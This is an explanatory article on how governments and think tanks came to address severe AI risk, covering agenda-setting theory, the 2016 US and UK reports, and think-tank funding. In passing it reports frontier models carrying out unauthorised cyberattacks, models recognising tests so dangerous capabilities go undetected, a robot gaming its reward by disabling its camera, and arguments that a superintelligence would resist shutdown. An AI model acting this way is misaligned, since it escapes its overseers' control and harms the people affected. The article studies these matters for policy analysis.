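# Government and Think-Tank Attention to AI Risk, and Whether It Is Warranted

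## What counts as policy attention, and when it is warranted

AI risk is the chance of severe, large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), through misuse, accident or loss of control. The term does not cover present harms such as biased hiring software. In the mid-2010s, the first governments to report on AI risk set aside its most severe possibilities as speculation. By the end of 2026, governments had founded institutes to test AI models, legislatures had passed laws on them, and candidates had fought a US election partly over them. Think tanks, organisations outside government that produce research and advice to influence policy, also came to take AI risk more seriously over this period.

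People in this dispute often confuse whether governments should study and monitor the risks with whether they should restrict AI development now. Someone can consistently support study and monitoring without supporting restrictions.

### The risks and the systems

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It counts both ordinary failures and loss of control as malfunctions. Systemic risks, such as job losses, come from widespread use rather than from any one attack or failure, and mostly belong to a different debate.

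Misuse means that a person sets out to do harm and AI makes it easier. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent (a system that acts with limited human oversight) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Biological weapons are a graver risk, but there is less direct evidence about them. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons, a decision that reflected uncertainty more than evidence of danger. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that by April 2026 experts at the International Dialogues on AI Safety were warning that AI's progress on tasks such as pathogen design was lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse.

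An accident involves no bad intent. Current systems fabricate information and write flawed code, and an agent that put flawed code into the control software of a power grid could black out a region before anyone noticed the mistake.

Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for it. A year later AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described frontier models that had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. Such an attack is outside human direction, but whether it counts as loss of control also depends on how quickly people can shut the system down.

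The most severe category is existential risk, which means human extinction or permanent and drastic damage to humanity's prospects. There is less evidence for the more severe risks. Bengio and colleagues find robust empirical evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity risks, while the case for risks from future capabilities rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

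A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro were in late 2025. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, such as a single system that could do the desk work of a tax accountant, a programmer and a paralegal as well as the people who now hold those jobs. Definitions of AGI differ, and some are much stricter. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in most fields, such as a system that could outdo a drug company's entire research staff, as well as its lawyers and managers. AP uses the word more loosely, for models that exceed human-level intelligence. The difference matters in drafting a statute, because a law that used the looser meaning would apply to a system earlier.

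### Forms of attention, from a speech to a ban

Policy attention is the official time and resources that go to a subject. Its forms commit a government to very different degrees.

1. A speech or hearing takes an afternoon and binds nobody. In December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, amid fears that powerful chips could have reached Beijing.
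2. An official report puts a government's name, or its money, behind an account of the problem. The *International AI Safety Report* drew on advisers whom more than 30 countries and international organisations had nominated. It makes no policy recommendations.
3. A research or testing body needs staff and a budget. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks; Britain's AI Security Institute is one.
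4. A voluntary commitment is a promise without a legal penalty. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on such promises, including internal and external safety auditors.
5. A binding rule is a legal duty with a penalty for breach. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a bill that Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe, would require developers to obtain approval before they release an advanced model.
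6. A ban forbids the activity outright, and a treaty can extend a limit across borders. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported.

This order ranks the steps by commitment, and a stronger commitment isn't necessarily more useful. A well-staffed testing body may do more good than a statute nobody can enforce. The steps can also be hard to tell apart. The September accord was voluntary, but by December the SI Force, a White House body, had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external auditors. Without a penalty for missing that deadline, the commitment is still voluntary, though a company that depends on the government's goodwill may feel obliged to comply.

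### How an issue reaches the agenda

The best-known explanation of why governments act on some problems and ignore others is John Kingdon's, from 1984. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, summarises it as three streams that usually develop separately. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as a problem for government. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, and those that are technically sound and easy to implement do best. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the public mood. An issue has a chance of government action when the streams meet in a brief "policy window". A crisis can open the window, and so can a "policy entrepreneur", an advocate or analyst who works across the streams and seizes an opportunity.

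The United States in late 2026 looks close to a textbook case. Unauthorised cyberattacks created a recognisable problem, Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills on frontier AI, and Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That question is a poor measure of worry about AI risk, because many voters object to data centres for their energy and water use.

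An issue can also reach the agenda without a policy being adopted. Signé explains that later scholars split Kingdon's window in two: problem and policy first combine to produce a proposal, and then party numbers and veto powers decide whether it is adopted. Institutions can obstruct even modest steps. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

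Public concern also draws policy attention selectively. Signé describes a 2024 study by Daniel Schiff, who found that public attention to AI on social media led attention in Congress when the public was discussing economics, but not when it was discussing ethics. It is unclear whether talk of catastrophe would act more like discussion of economics or of ethics.

Before Kingdon wrote about policy windows, Anthony Downs had described how they close. In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), he argued that public attention to most major domestic problems goes through a cycle of five stages. At first only experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then a dramatic series of events brings "alarmed discovery", along with great confidence that society can fix the problem. In the third stage, people learn what a fix would cost and who benefits from things as they are. Interest fades in the fourth, and in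 the fifth the problem settles into a limbo with occasional revivals. Downs thought that the programmes and agencies created at the peak almost always persist, and often still have some effect.

Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, checked the idea against 2,071 foundings, closures and reorganisations of US federal bodies between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade. In five areas where they compared activity before and after the peak, it was on average 66% greater afterwards. Their count measures organisational activity, not results, since a pointless reorganisation counts the same as a useful one. It does suggest that a surge of attention has some lasting effect.

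AI risk fits Downs's issue-attention cycle imperfectly. Downs thought that conditions are usually far worse before the public notices a problem than when it does. AI grows more capable every year, so its risks are more likely to get worse after the public notices them, and public interest could fade while they grow.

Alarmed discovery often needs a trigger, which Kingdon called a "focusing event". Thomas Birkland later tightened the definition, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) adopts his version. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of harm, concerns a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public almost simultaneously. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events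 change the dominant issues in their field.

Changing the law is harder than getting attention. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but school shootings capture attention and seldom change policy. DeLeo and colleagues argue that even COVID-19 fell outside the classic definition of a focusing event, because experts had expected a pandemic and it unfolded slowly. Officials tend to learn of such crises through indicators, which are numbers that accumulate over time. AI risk reaches officials both through rising measures of capability and through occasional news about something a system has done.

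None of this shows whether governments are right to pay attention, since they can take up a trivial problem when the politics are favourable and neglect a serious one for decades when they are not.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting to act on a new technology makes it harder to change. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't know what harms to avoid. By the time they know, other technologies and many livelihoods depend on it. Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have altered the car's design, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Now the effects are obvious, but change is slow and expensive.

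Collingridge thought early prediction hopeless, so he advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to undo. Croy objects that this advice depends on the very foresight Collingridge ruled out. Watching for errors costs money, and nobody in 1908 could have said how much to spend watching for air pollution. The errors might also be trivial or rare, so people need a rough forecast of how bad they could be before deciding how much to spend. The objection seems right, and it weakens the dilemma as well as the advice, because people usually know something about a technology's effects before it is too late to act.

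Technological risks have historically been controlled better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points to decades of success in two kinds of case relevant to AI. In one, the technology is new but causes harm in a familiar way, as with pollutants from combustion. In the other, engineers and operators have built precaution into complex systems, as in nuclear power and civil aviation. Control has worked less well where a technology's capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined.

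Frontier AI's general-purpose capability is about as diffuse as a technology gets, which makes it hard to regulate. But developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, Bengio and colleagues estimate, so few organisations can do it and regulators can identify them. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, undo part of that advantage because nobody can recall them after release.

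Even in the success stories, regulators typically lagged behind and then caught up. Millions of dirty cars, for example, were on the road before anyone cleaned them up. The law review article counts this as success only where the delay does not lead to sudden or irreversible damage. This approach would not work for an existential risk, because regulators could not catch up afterwards.

### Four tests

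Whether a government should engage with a risk, and how, turns on four questions:

1. Do private actors lack sufficient reason to manage the risk themselves?
2. Can government do something that helps?
3. Is acting now better than acting later?
4. Do the benefits exceed the costs, including displaced attention and bad rules?

The usual argument about private incentives is that innovation brings concrete, immediate gains to identifiable people, while its harms are delayed and fall on everyone. To see how far private and social losses can differ, suppose a company is worth V and its product has a probability p of causing harm H. Even if courts made the company pay all it could, it would lose at most V, so its expected loss is p × min(H, V), while society's is p × H. For a company worth $1 trillion and a 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster, the company's expected loss is $10 billion and society's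 is $100 billion, so the company would bear only a tenth of the expected harm.

Competition can widen the gap, because fast development creates pressure to put speed before risk management. Companies plainly have some reason to be careful, since twelve of them published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. But by this arithmetic, that reason is not sufficient when the harm could exceed the company's worth. This is a better argument for regulation than the one Senator Elizabeth Warren made to AP, that Huang's conduct shows why the industry needs laws, because one executive's behaviour is weak evidence about a whole industry.

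Even when private incentives fail, officials may not do better. They need technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support, and AI badly strains their technical competence. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability can go undetected. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee. A public testing body might produce knowledge that companies would rather keep to themselves, but official approval based on tests that a model can recognise could be worse than no approval, because people would trust it.

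Whether officials should act now or wait depends on how much they would learn by waiting and how much harder it would become to act in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues call this choice the evidence dilemma. The form of a measure also matters, because a rule that lapses unless a legislature renews it does less damage if it turns out to be mistaken.

Policy attention has downsides beyond the burden on companies. Attention is scarce, and Signé warns that a poorly managed agenda lets low-impact issues consume resources while critical ones go unaddressed. Even a harmless hearing takes a day the committee could have given to another issue. Rules can delay useful products in healthcare or research, lock in methods that do not work, or serve the companies they are supposed to restrain (regulatory capture).

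These questions can only be answered for a specific measure, because "AI regulation" in general is too vague. A ban on superintelligence and a small testing institute might get the same answer on private incentives but completely different answers on cost.

### Monitoring and restriction

Monitoring gathers information about AI systems and their risks through means such as model tests, incident records and audits. Restriction prevents or delays the training or release of a model. A measure's place on the ladder of commitment does not determine which kind it is. For example, Purser's institute wants the law to require audits of every frontier developer. That rule would be binding, but if a bad audit did not block a release, it would still only be monitoring.

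One objection to licensing AI models is that nobody yet knows which properties make a model dangerous, so a licensing office would block useful models, pass harmful ones and write today's guesses into law. This is a serious objection to the approval requirement in the MONITOR Act, because it concerns both whether government can help and what harm it would do by trying. It has almost no force against a testing institute, since ignorance about which properties matter is the reason to fund measurement, and a legislature can cut the institute's budget if it finds nothing. Someone could therefore accept every premise of the objection, vote against licensing and still vote for the institute.

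Legislators could face that choice in practice, because each of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would both create an evaluations regime and give the government power to block dangerous models. A legislator who accepts the objection could keep the evaluations and remove the power to block models.

Some objections apply to both. If advanced AI posed no severe risk, testing for such risk would also waste money. Closing an institute may be harder than it sounds, since government bodies persisted and multiplied in Peters and Hogwood's data. And monitoring is of little use to a government that cannot act on what it learns, as when an institute identifies a dangerous open-weight model a week after its release, too late to act.

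## 2014–2017: The first official reports set superintelligence aside

A few academics and some very famous people brought severe AI risk to governments' attention. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine better than people at most intellectual work might also be better at designing machines, so its abilities could grow very quickly. It would pursue whatever goal its makers managed to specify, and almost any goal would give it reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. Bostrom concluded that researchers should learn to control such a system before anyone could build one.

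A British government publication addressed the wider subject of existential risk the same year. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, devoted his annual report to innovation and risk, and its volume of evidence included a six-page chapter by two Oxford researchers, *Managing existential risk from emerging technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014). Beckstead and Ord urged policymakers to consider unlikely events that could cause human extinction. They granted that new technologies had so far done far more good than harm, noting that average British income had risen more than sevenfold in 150 years, but they made an exception for unprecedented risks that could threaten large parts of the globe or human survival.

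Beckstead and Ord's chapter did not commit the government to anything, and it appeared under a disclaimer that contributors' views were not official policy. *Unprecedented technological risks* (2014), a policy brief by Beckstead and colleagues from the same year, attributed a shortage of regulation to markets and politics, but it called first for research, monitoring and guidance at a global level.

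The warnings that politicians later repeated came from better-known people. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, compared developing AI to "summoning the demon".

Many people who worked on AI thought this was silly. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. The comparison works if the danger is remote and would build up slowly in plain sight, as crowding on Mars would. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of Hawking's co-authors, later compared AI development to a plan to move everyone to Mars without asking what they would breathe. Ng and Russell disagree about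 whether people could solve the problem after it arrives.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours rapid innovation, gave its satirical annual "Luddite Award" in January 2016 to the "alarmists" who foresaw an AI apocalypse. ITIF worried that frightening talk would turn the public and legislators against AI research.

### The White House inquiry

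In 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy ran five public workshops on AI, one of them on safety and control. More than 2,000 people attended in person. The office also asked the public for written comments and received 161. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a National Science and Technology Council report dated 12 October 2016, drew on both the workshops and the comments. The council coordinates science policy across federal agencies, so its report had an official standing that the British chapter lacked.

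Most of the report dealt with systems already in use or nearly so, such as self-driving cars, drones and software that helps judges set bail. It spent a few paragraphs on superintelligence, describing an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems design better AI systems and machines quickly become far more capable than people. It acknowledged that the worst version ends in human extinction.

The council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that nobody would achieve general AI, its usual term for AGI, for "at least decades". The covering letter called human-level general intelligence very unlikely within 20 years, or before late 2036. The council's reasons were that decades of attempts to extend narrow systems into general ones had made little progress, and that AI researchers had a long record of optimism. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted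 that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years.

The council's own evidence did not justify that much confidence. It cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040, so many of them presumably saw a real chance of it before 2036. The survey may have leaned towards early dates, since Bostrom co-wrote it and part of the sample came from conferences on general AI. But the council also cited a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. If that is true, a confident prediction of late arrival is as doubtful as one of early arrival.

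### What the respondents asked for

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the control of advanced AI, collected excerpts from the public comments in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. MIRI chose the excerpts, so they show the range of opinion but not how common each view was.

Bostrom's institute proposed four research topics:

- **Scalable oversight:** how to keep a system behaving as intended when people can rarely check its work.
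- **Interruptibility:** how to remove any incentive a learning system has to resist people who try to stop it.
- **Reward hacking:** how to prevent a system from satisfying the letter of its objective in a destructive way.
- **Value learning:** how to infer what people want from what they do, even though people aren't perfectly rational.

Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, retold an old estimate by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good had seen a claim that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth £100 billion to the British economy, and guessed that an "ultraintelligent" machine might be worth a million times as much. That comes to £100 quadrillion, but Good added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might do that much harm instead.

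Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that officials should avoid alarming language without a quantifiable risk, and that doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and school debating clubs. He had a point about language, because officials who describe a speculative risk as a known one mislead people. But nobody could have quantified the risk in 2016, even if it was large, so the lack of a number wasn't evidence that it was small.

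Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, argued that fears of rogue AI wrongly assume that machines can become sentient, and that AI "operates within the parameters that humans permit". The worried researchers were not claiming that machines would become sentient. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in his own submission that consciousness was irrelevant. He worried that a system might pursue its programmed goals too effectively when those goals differed from what its makers intended.

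Stephen Smith wrote for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States, that most AI researchers doubted the superintelligence Bostrom described. He said false perceptions of threat should not curtail research, but he also called safety research urgent. He suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could still oversee them, and gave high-speed financial trading as an example of the danger.

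Soares, by contrast, recommended against broad regulatory intervention because he thought the future of AI too uncertain and its near-term benefits too large. He preferred technical research and cooperation between developers. The organisation most worried about superintelligence therefore wanted less regulation than a scientific society that mostly didn't believe in it. The council reported that commenters generally agreed that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at that time. In 2016 the two camps mainly argued about whether the long-term problem deserved research money and official attention, and rarely about restrictions.

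### "Almost exactly the same policies"

The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". Its main argument was that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not those concerns were justified. It held that the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety, and to fund research on longer-term capabilities.

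Both camps liked this. MIRI called the recommendations on general AI reasonable. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, wrote that the council "wisely ignores" the prospect of machines supplanting people (Bundy 2017, *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*). That isn't quite accurate, since the council did recommend some research and monitoring with general AI in mind.

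Suppose a policy costs C, brings a benefit b in any case, and brings a further benefit B if the fears are justified, which has probability p. The policy is worth adopting if b + pB > C. The council's argument holds when b alone exceeds C, because the policy is then worth adopting whatever p is. If b is less than C, the decision can depend on p.

A hypothetical testing programme costs $100 million, prevents $20 million of ordinary faults, and would avert a $100 billion loss if the fears are justified. If the fears are certainly unfounded, the programme wastes $80 million, but it breaks even once the probability that they are justified reaches 0.08%, or one in 1,250. The council's claim therefore implies that hardly any near-term policy resembles this one, which is plausible for some policies but not for others.

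| Policy | Value if the fears are unfounded | Added value if they are justified | Same choice either way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | Stops ordinary hackers | Makes dangerous systems harder to steal or misuse | Yes |
| Safety research | Makes cars and robots more reliable | Helps people control much stronger systems | Yes, but the right budget differs |
| Forecasting | Helps plan research and training | Gives early warning | Yes |
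| Capability thresholds that trigger precautions | Little, at some cost | Precautions arrive before the danger does | No |
| Required tests for dangerous capabilities before release | Some, with delay | Could stop a catastrophic release | No |
| Limits on development | Negative, because people lose useful products | Could prevent a catastrophe | No |

Safety research best supports the council's position. Speakers at the workshops repeatedly discussed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper. Its first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at the workshop on safety and now runs the AI company Anthropic. The paper uses a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. For example, if its designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera. That flaw is worth fixing in a cleaning robot, and it would be far more dangerous in a system that ran a power station.

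Even here, a government that took the fears seriously would spend more on research and direct the money to problems that a maker of cleaning robots could ignore. Federal agencies spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015 and expected to spend $1.2 billion in 2016, so the alarm that ITIF complained about hadn't stopped that funding. None of the council's 23 recommendations set aside a share of research funding for safety.

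Testing is worthwhile whatever anyone thinks of superintelligence, but which tests get written depends on which fears the tester takes seriously. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told the safety workshop that the best protection against unintended outcomes was to list the bad things that could happen and write a test for each. The council illustrated the need for such tests with a photo-captioning program that was accurate overall but had labelled some dark-skinned people as gorillas. A tester who considers fears of superintelligence absurd will never list "conceals its abilities" or "resists shutdown" among the bad things that could happen, and so won't write tests for them.

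The argument fails for thresholds and limits, as the government's own practice elsewhere shows. A federal rule that took effect in August 2016 allowed small commercial drones to fly, but only in daylight, at 400 feet or below, within the operator's sight and never over people. The aviation authority planned to relax those conditions as experience showed how to do so safely. The Defense Department required senior officials to review weapons that could select and attack targets on their own, once before formal development and again before fielding. Officials were willing to impose limits in advance when they could picture the harm, but they proposed none for general AI because they believed it was decades away.

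The argument depends largely on that belief. If general AI is 30 years off, a government can postpone thresholds and limits even if the fears are entirely justified, because its near-term policies are the same either way. If general AI is eight years off, the right near-term policies depend on whether the fears are justified. The argument therefore adds no independent reason to set superintelligence aside, and the forecast behind it was weak.

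The council did qualify its claim with "almost exactly", and it could not have done much else in 2016. No system came close to the abilities in question, and nobody knew how to write a threshold for them. The council's recommendations were mostly sensible for that year, but it should have said something about when its conclusion would stop applying.

### Obama's benchmarks

The council did suggest ways of noticing that general AI was getting closer. Researchers at the workshops had proposed three kinds of milestone:

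1. A single system handles broad, loosely structured tasks, such as a robot that does all routine housecleaning as well as a person.
2. One method replaces several that had each suited a different kind of problem.
3. Researchers crack a specific technical challenge, above all "transfer learning", in which a system that has learned one task can quickly pick up related ones.

The council recommended that a federal subcommittee monitor such milestones, at home and abroad, and report to senior officials. It recommended no further action if a milestone was reached.

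President Barack Obama described a similar plan to *Wired* that autumn. He thought general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. But he had talked to people like Musk, and he thought it somewhat prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general AI was approaching. If it took three or five decades, he said, later generations would see it coming and "figure it out".

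Obama's plan is better than ignoring the problem, and it answers Bostrom's argument if progress is slow. But it also needs people who keep watching and have the power to act on what they see, and Obama left office three months after the report appeared.

### Britain: scrutiny now, rules later

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published its report on the same day as the White House report. The committee, a group of backbench MPs, had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The government couldn't produce one, so the committee had opened an inquiry.

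The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) records its first hearing, which the chair, Nicola Blackwood, opened with Elon Musk's comparison of developing AI to summoning a demon. Nick Jennings of the Royal Society replied that general AI was "an extremely long way away", but he wanted public discussion to start at once. He compared two precedents. Baroness Warnock's inquiry into the ethics of IVF in the 1980s had led to a respected regulator for fertility treatment, whereas he thought nobody had engaged the public early enough about genetically modified crops.

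Witnesses also made the first version of the argument that it was "too early" to regulate AI. The trade body techUK warned that regulation at this stage could stifle innovation and lose Britain its lead. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, wanted testing first and regulation once people knew more about the issues. His version is stronger because it explains how waiting would produce knowledge. Engineers would test driverless cars in a controlled place, and regulators would learn from what went wrong. The argument is weaker for a system that doesn't exist yet, or for one whose first serious failure would be too large to learn from.

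The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) concluded that it was too soon for sector-wide rules, but vital that careful scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social questions begin immediately. It recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. The commission's duties would include advising the government on any regulation needed to limit AI's progression.

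That duty is easy to miss in a report mostly about skills and robotics funding, but it meant the proposed commission would be a permanent body whose job included asking whether it was time for limits. The White House plan had no such body. The idea came partly from people worried about superintelligence. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and three allied organisations had asked for a commission modelled on Warnock's, and the institute later noted that the MPs had drawn on testimony from its researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. The government did not set up the commission in that form, but in 2018 it founded a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation with a partly similar remit.

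In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation, and that governments should regulate it before a disaster instead of waiting for one, as they usually do. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, objected to making rules before anyone knew exactly what they were dealing with. Musk answered that a new agency should first learn what was going on and then write rules. This was close to what the MPs had recommended, though Musk's tone was more urgent.

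The House of Lords committee on AI published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in April 2018. The report concentrated on narrow systems and concluded that blanket AI-specific regulation would be inappropriate at that stage, since existing regulators could handle their own sectors. It came closest to long-term risk in a proposed voluntary code of five principles, the last of which was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. Like the White House and the Commons before it, the committee did not say when firmer rules should follow. From 2024, opponents of binding laws again argued for waiting, by then with more evidence on both sides.

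### Forecasts that events overtook

The National Science and Technology Council's prediction about human-level AI runs until 2036, so nobody can call it wrong yet, and whether it holds will depend partly on how human-level AI is defined. Several claims that supported it have already failed. The council thought it infeasible to generalise a single narrow system, because each application seemed to need its own methods. By 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3, a single network trained to predict text, could translate, write verse and produce simple computer code. It came close to the second and third milestones on the council's list within four years. The council had illustrated transfer learning with a translation program that might learn to write Russian poetry. Robots that clean a whole house as well as a person have proved harder to build.

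The unauthorised cyberattacks by frontier models that AP described in 2026 contradicted Day's assurance that AI stays within the limits people permit. Hagemann had cited OpenAI as proof that the private sector was ahead of the problem, because it was a non-profit that did not need to make money. OpenAI set up a profit-seeking arm in 2019. Obama expected his grandchildren's generation to deal with general AI, but ten years after his interview Congress had bills before it that would let the government block dangerous models.

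One of the council's warnings has held up well. In 2016 it noted that academics and companies still published most basic AI research, but warned that monitoring would become harder if competition made the companies secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing competition as one reason.

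## 2018–2023: Foundations and think tanks build a policy community

Governments hired few people to do the continuous monitoring of AI that the 2016 plans called for. From 2019, Open Philanthropy, a private foundation in San Francisco, funded many of the people who took up this work. The foundation, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways of doing good, and had already made risk from advanced AI one of its main causes.

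The first big result was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Georgetown University in Washington announced on 28 February 2019 (Muehlhauser, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, 2019). Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records a founding grant of $55 million over five years, awarded that January. The foundation expected demands for government action to become more frequent as AI improved, and expected their effects to depend on details nobody could foresee in 2019. It therefore paid for advisers and left the choice of policies open. It also shared the concern of Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, who had argued in *Technology Roulette* that national security officials focus too much on technological superiority, which isn't the same as security. A country can lead in AI and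 still suffer an accident or stumble into an arms race.

CSET's founders had Washington credentials that the Oxford philosophers of 2014 lacked. Jason Matheny, its director, had run the research agency of the US intelligence services. His colleagues included a CIA specialist in Chinese technology, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded CSET. The foundation wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. It granted CSET another $8 million in January 2021. Matheny left for the White House that March, but the foundation granted a further $38.9 million in August. Together with the initial grant, this came to about $102 million. Within a few years, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports.

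Britain had smaller organizations. The Centre for the Governance of AI began in 2018 inside Bostrom's institute at Oxford, under the political scientist Allan Dafoe, and became an independent non-profit in 2021. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, worked on extreme risks, giving priority to AI and engineered pandemics.

The RAND Corporation is far older and has advised the US military since the 1940s. Matheny became its chief executive in 2022, and the foundation continued to fund his work there. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, a record from Moskovitz and Tuna's own foundation, lists a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023 for Matheny to spend at his discretion. He used it for projects including a technology policy training programme and a new centre for China studies. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security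 Policy Center* records a later $6 million on the same terms.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service started in 2022. It trains fellows with a technical background, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and helps them find posts for a year or two in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon's first $2.9 million also came from Open Philanthropy.

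### How the institutes reach officials

Published research is the most visible part of a think tank's work, but much of its value comes after publication, when an official who needs to know within days how much China depends on imported chipmaking machines can call the person who wrote the report on it.

Briefings matter because legislators have little staff support. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes British MPs with three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems, and members of the House of Lords with no dedicated staff. She estimated that 80–85% of parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. For many of them, a 45-minute meeting may be their longest conversation about AI all year.

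In September 2023 Jeff Alstott, who directed RAND's centre on technology and security policy, gave the same advice in public testimony to a Senate subcommittee, making six recommendations.

Institutes also lend their staff to government. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and non-profits. While Matheny was at the White House, he used the act to bring in Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy, according to documents in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university monthly.

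Finally, an institute can draft text for officials to edit or throw away. This saves overworked officials days of writing and lets the institute propose the first definitions and thresholds, which often determine what a rule does. This work is also the hardest for outsiders to see, because officials rarely publish early drafts.

### Two governments come to the subject another way

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, through that year's defence bill. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Its 15 members included executives of Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Matheny was also a member, as was Andrew Moore, who had spoken at the White House safety workshop and had since moved to Google.

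In their final report, published in March 2021, the commissioners wrote that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. They wanted armed forces ready for AI by 2025, federal spending on non-defence AI research that doubled each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and tighter controls on the export of chipmaking equipment to China. They took accidents seriously, and asked for better testing of military AI and a public pledge that only people would decide to use nuclear weapons. But they opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, and they argued for the spending on the grounds that China might win, which was close to the thinking Danzig had criticised.

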